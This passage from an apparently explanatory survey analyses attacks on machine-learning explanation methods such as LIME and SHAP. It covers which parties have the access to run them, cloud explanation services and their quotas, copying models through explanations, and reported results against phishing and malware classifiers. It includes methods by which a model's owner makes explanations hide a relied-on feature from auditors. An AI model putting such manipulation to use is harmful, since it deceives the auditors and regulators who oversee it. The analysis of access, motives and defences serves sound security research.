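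*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) offers a defense for LIME and SHAP that works on black-box models. It uses a form of anomaly detection, based on a data point's nearest neighbors, to detect whether a model is hiding the features it relies on. In tests on several real datasets, it detected the deception and exposed the hidden features. These tests used an earlier attack, in which the model behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate than on real ones. Makrut instead exploits the gap between labels and probabilities, so the defense may not detect it.

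## Who has the required access in deployed systems

Most people who use a network can't get its weights, but the company that runs it has them. Four parties could attack an explanation, and each sees and controls different parts of the system.

| Party | What they usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| A person who only submits inputs | The decision, or less | Their own input |
| A customer who receives explanations | Predictions and explanations for their own inputs | Their own inputs, as often as the quota allows |
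| A supplier of a model or data | The weights, or part of the training data | The model or the data, before delivery |
| The model's owner | Everything in the running system | Everything, including the explanation software |

A disloyal employee has much of their employer's access, and an intruder may too. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues survey more than 70 publications, up to March 2024, on attacks that target or exploit explanations. They find that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the explanation method. They conclude that developers and malicious insiders could carry out these attacks, but an ordinary user would first have to gain enough access to the model.

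### People who only submit inputs

A loan applicant or the owner of a website scanned by a security tool usually learns only the outcome. A malware author may learn that a filter blocked a file, but the explanation goes to the analyst. The malware author can rewrite the file freely but won't know whether the explanation changed.

This rules out AttaXAI, which needs an explanation map for every query, and eXIAA, which needs at least one. The attacker could add random noise, use a trigger someone else planted, or prepare the input on a substitute model. A substitute is easiest to find if the operator fine-tuned a public network. The attacker would still have to guess the explanation method and would get no feedback on the result.

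In many published examples, the attacker alters somebody else's input. Pachl and colleagues describe an attacker who changes a CT scan so that the explanation map highlights the wrong region while the diagnosis stays the same, and a radiologist then takes the biopsy from the wrong place. The patient has no reason to do this, and an outsider would need to alter the scan between the scanner and the classifier. Papers on input manipulation usually assume this access, but it may be harder to get than the model's weights, especially if the hospital uses a publicly available model.

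### Customers who receive explanations

Cloud platforms offer explanations as an option for the models they host. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a service that returns a score for each feature along with the prediction. For images, it returns an overlay that marks the most relevant pixels or regions. The company that uploads the model chooses between three methods:

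- Sampled Shapley estimates SHAP-style credit from a sample of feature orders.
- Integrated gradients works as described earlier, and only on differentiable models.
- XRAI divides the image into small regions and ranks them by the integrated-gradients scores inside them.

XRAI might resist some of the weaker attacks. If random noise only shuffles relevance among neighboring pixels, a region's total hardly changes, so an attacker has to move relevance from one region to another. Neither AttaXAI nor eXIAA was tested on XRAI. Google Cloud warns that feature attributions are vulnerable to the same sort of adversarial attacks as predictions.

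The platform's quota is not a major obstacle to a query-based attack. Google Cloud allows 600 explanation requests a minute for each project and region, compared with 30,000 ordinary prediction requests. At that rate, AttaXAI's 50,000 queries would take about 83 minutes. However, all of a project's applications and IP addresses share its quota, according to an older copy of Google Cloud's documentation. An attacker who used the whole quota would leave none for other users, and the project's owner would probably notice. An attack that used a tenth of the quota would attract less attention and take about 14 hours.

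Google Cloud stopped adding features to this service on March 16, 2026, and will shut down its interfaces on March 16, 2027. Amazon Web Services (AWS) still documents real-time explanations in *Model Explainability*. Its service uses Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, the reply contains the predictions and a numerical score for each feature and class. For text, the service can score separate parts of the passage.

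The model's owner has to set up the AWS explainer in advance. AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression* describes a rule the owner can add to decide, record by record, which predictions get an explanation. For instance, a lender could use it to explain only refusals. But a caller can override this rule with a setting in the request, so anyone with direct access to the endpoint could ask for explanations of approved loans too.

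Outsiders rarely have direct access to these services, which are built for developers. The company that rents one usually puts its own website or app in front of the model and decides whether users see numerical scores, a colored picture, a sentence such as "your income was too low", or no explanation. It can also set a usage limit for each user far below the platform's. AttaXAI's assumption that the attacker gets numerical explanations on every query therefore fits a business customer with access to the programming interface better than a member of the public.

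AttaXAI's results also don't apply directly to these services. Tamam and colleagues attacked gradient-based explanations of images, whereas Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley estimate their scores by sampling. If two requests for the same input return slightly different scores, the attacker has to separate the effect of each change to the input from the sampling error, which probably takes more queries.

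### What released explanations give away

A customer can also use explanations to gain more access. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers use explanations to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct private inputs. The review excludes attacks that only alter an explanation, but copying is still relevant here because it gives the attacker a substitute model with full access to the substitute's weights.

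Linear models are the easiest to copy. If the features are independent, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. Suppose income, in thousands, gets a score of 2 at 50 and a score of 2.5 at 51. The weight must be 0.5 and the average 46. A customer who then sees another person's explanation, with a score of 7 for income, can work out that this person earns 60,000.

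Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved exact recovery of this kind for linear regression with exact SHAP values. Luo and colleagues tested an approximate version on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In their attack, the attacker first uses their own queries to learn how inputs and explanations are related, then reconstructs another customer's inputs from a leaked or shared report.

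Neural networks are harder to copy, and how much harder depends on the network and on what the service returns. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues review, copying a small network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 10 queries if each returned a gradient, and 1,000 if each returned only a label. Another attack needed 2.5 million gradient queries to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would take almost three days at 600 queries a minute. That attack was also less effective on CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, which Google's service returns, than with the simple gradient.

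The models that are easiest to copy are of little use for forging an explanation by changing an input. In the linear example, raising income by 1 changes income's score by 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so no small change can move the credit from income to age. Forgery of this kind requires the sharp bends in a large network's function, and large networks are hard to copy. Some of the attacks in the review also train the copy to reproduce the target's explanations. This should make the copy a better substitute for the target when forging explanations, but the reviewed studies did not measure that.

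Turning off the explanation service wouldn't stop every customer, because some can compute explanations themselves. Oksuz and colleagues list this as one of five ways to obtain an explanation and note that it works even when the service returns only predictions. But it takes longer, since a search like AttaXAI's could need 50 million predictions with LIME, or about 28 hours at Google's limit. It also requires the operator to be using LIME or a method that gives similar explanations.

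Query quotas are a weak defense against copying a model. One reviewed attack closely imitated a logistic regression model for breast cancer data after 100 queries, a number that could pass for normal use.

Customers of a language model that returns only text get no gradients and no scores for the words in their prompt. They can ask the model why it gave an answer, but the reply is more generated text, not an attribution computed from the model. They could delete words from the prompt one at a time and compare the answers, but without probabilities this gives only a crude measure of each word's influence. Oksuz and colleagues find few mature privacy attacks on the explanation interfaces of language models, and Pachl and colleagues call attacks on text explanations underexplored.

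### Suppliers

A supplier who trains a model can use fine-tuning and planted triggers to attack its explanations, but loses control of the model on delivery. After that, the supplier doesn't normally see the customer's inputs or choose the explanation method.

A trustworthy explanation service doesn't protect the customer from a dishonest supplier. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* notes that attributions depend entirely on the model and its training data. If a company uploads a network that its supplier manipulated to produce misleading explanations, the platform will correctly compute those explanations.

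People who supply only data generally have much less influence, but they have more over example-based explanations. Google Cloud also offers these explanations, which list the stored examples, typically training images, that the network represents as most similar to the input. Someone who contributes images to that collection can affect which ones are listed, even without changing the network's weights. For example, they could add many near-copies of one misleading picture, which might then fill the list. This would require write access to the collection and a guess about which inputs matter, but no queries.

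### Owners

The model's owner has the access these attacks require, because the owner holds the weights, chooses the explanation method and can run an attack for any number of steps. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that an owner can make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations of a biased model.

The effort an owner needs depends on what the auditor can check. If the auditor reads only the owner's reports, the owner can invent the explanations and needs no attack. If the auditor can query the model and compute LIME or SHAP independently, the owner has to manipulate the model itself, with an attack such as Makrut or the one by Slack and colleagues. An auditor who also has the weights, the training data and an earlier version of the model can run more tests, such as checking whether the weights changed suspiciously.

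Pachl and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to prove that nobody has altered an explanation. A signature would expose an intruder who replaced the explanation on its way to the user. It would not stop an owner from signing a false explanation. It also would not reveal an altered input, because the software would compute a misleading map from that input and sign it as usual.

### Six attacks on security tools

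Experiments by Mia and Pritom allow a rough comparison between attackers who control part of the system and those who control only an input. The researchers tried six published attacks on classifiers for phishing sites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. The classifiers included logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two small neural networks. For each task, the researchers picked one "protected" feature for the attacker to hide, such as whether a site uses HTTPS or whether a connection had failed logins.

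| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling, against SHAP | A wrapper around the model | Hid the protected feature on all four tasks |
| Slack and colleagues' attack, against LIME and SHAP | The deployed model | Lowered the protected feature's rank on all four tasks |
| Makrut, against LIME | The model's weights | Worked on all four tasks |
| Biased sampling, against SHAP | The reference data for the explanation | Consistent with two versions of SHAP, erratic with two others |
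| Genetic search, against SHAP | The input | Feature order almost unchanged |
| Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack, rebuilt, against integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | The input | Succeeded on 4 of 200 samples |

The first attack swaps the scores of cases that the model ranks next to each other. In the phishing detector, HTTPS was the second most important feature before the attack, with an average SHAP score of 0.1. The attack reduced that score to almost zero. Two other versions of the attack left the feature visible. Mia and Pritom list using several explanation methods as a defense, but when they checked the manipulated model with Kernel SHAP and LIME, the results were similar to those of the first explanation method.

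Makrut was less thorough. In the intrusion detector, it lowered the average relevance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved the feature from first to third. The detector's F1 score also fell from 82.1 to 76.9. An owner could hide that drop from an auditor, but a supplier might have to explain it to a customer. On the other tasks, the score hardly changed.

In the biased-sampling attack, the attacker manipulates SHAP's explanations without changing the model. SHAP compares each input with a set of reference examples, and the attacker chooses these so that the protected feature seems less important. In one case, the paper reports a 200% reduction for failed logins, meaning the score changed from positive to negative but kept its size. A user who ranks features by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, would see no reduction. An auditor can test whether the model's outputs for the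 reference examples look like those for a random sample of the training data, but only with access to both.

Mia and Pritom assign the first four attacks to an "auditor" and the last two to "anyone". The "auditor" label is confusing because a real auditor is more often the target of these attacks. Makrut also requires retraining the model, which is the owner's or supplier's job.

Access may not be the only reason for the large difference between the two groups. The first four attacks only had to make one feature look less important, while the last two tried to reproduce a target explanation, which is harder. The tests also used public datasets, so they don't show that anyone has attacked the explanations of a deployed security tool.

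### Who gains

If an attack changes the explanation but not the prediction, the person who submits the input gets the same decision. A loan applicant gains nothing from being refused for a different reason. The attack helps the attacker only if somebody reads the explanation and acts on it. Mia and Pritom give the example of an analyst who consults the explanation before taking down a website. If the detector correctly flags the site but the explanation is absurd, the analyst may dismiss the alarm.

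According to Vadillo and colleagues, which attacks make sense depends on who reads the explanation. In automated systems such as driverless cars or mass content filtering, nobody has time to read one, so the attacker only needs to cause a wrong label. Attacks that change the explanation matter most where people need the reason more than the prediction. An engineer told that a machine will fail also needs to know which part to replace, and a rejected borrower who gets the wrong reason may spend a year correcting the wrong problem.

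The reader's expertise affects how much access the attacker needs. A reader with no expertise might accept almost any map, so an untargeted attack such as eXIAA could be enough. Someone with moderate knowledge expects the explanation to fit either the visible features of the input or the predicted class. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert will recognize a wrong label or explanation, and that the attacker can succeed only by exploiting ambiguity, for example by highlighting a second object that is in the picture. That requires a targeted attack, which generally needs access to the model's weights or tens of thousands of queries.

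An attacker who wants to discredit a system has an easier task, because the explanation doesn't have to be plausible. Vadillo and colleagues mention explanations that attribute a refused loan to the applicant's race or religion, which would make the lender's model look discriminatory. A competitor or an activist might want this, but the lender could recompute the explanation on the original application and show that the two differ.

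Another proposed attack confirms a human error. If a doctor has made a wrong diagnosis and the model would have given the right one, the attacker changes the model's answer to match the doctor's. This could do serious harm because the model's second opinion would no longer reveal the mistake. However, the attacker would have to know about the mistake before the model processes the scan.

Owners have the clearest motive to manipulate explanations, though it depends on the feature they would be hiding. A lender whose model relies on gender can face legal and public pressure if an explanation reveals it. The operator of a phishing detector has no obvious reason to hide that it checks for HTTPS. In Mia and Pritom's data, all the harmless sites used HTTPS and about half of the phishing sites did not.

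Vadillo and colleagues argue for their conclusions but didn't test them on people. Mia and Pritom cite earlier research in which users relied more on a model's accuracy than on its explanations, and infer that people would keep trusting a manipulated explanation as long as the predictions were good. The same finding could also mean that false explanations change few decisions, because users pay little attention to explanations. A regulator looking for discrimination has more reason to rely on explanations, since accuracy reveals little about which features a model uses.
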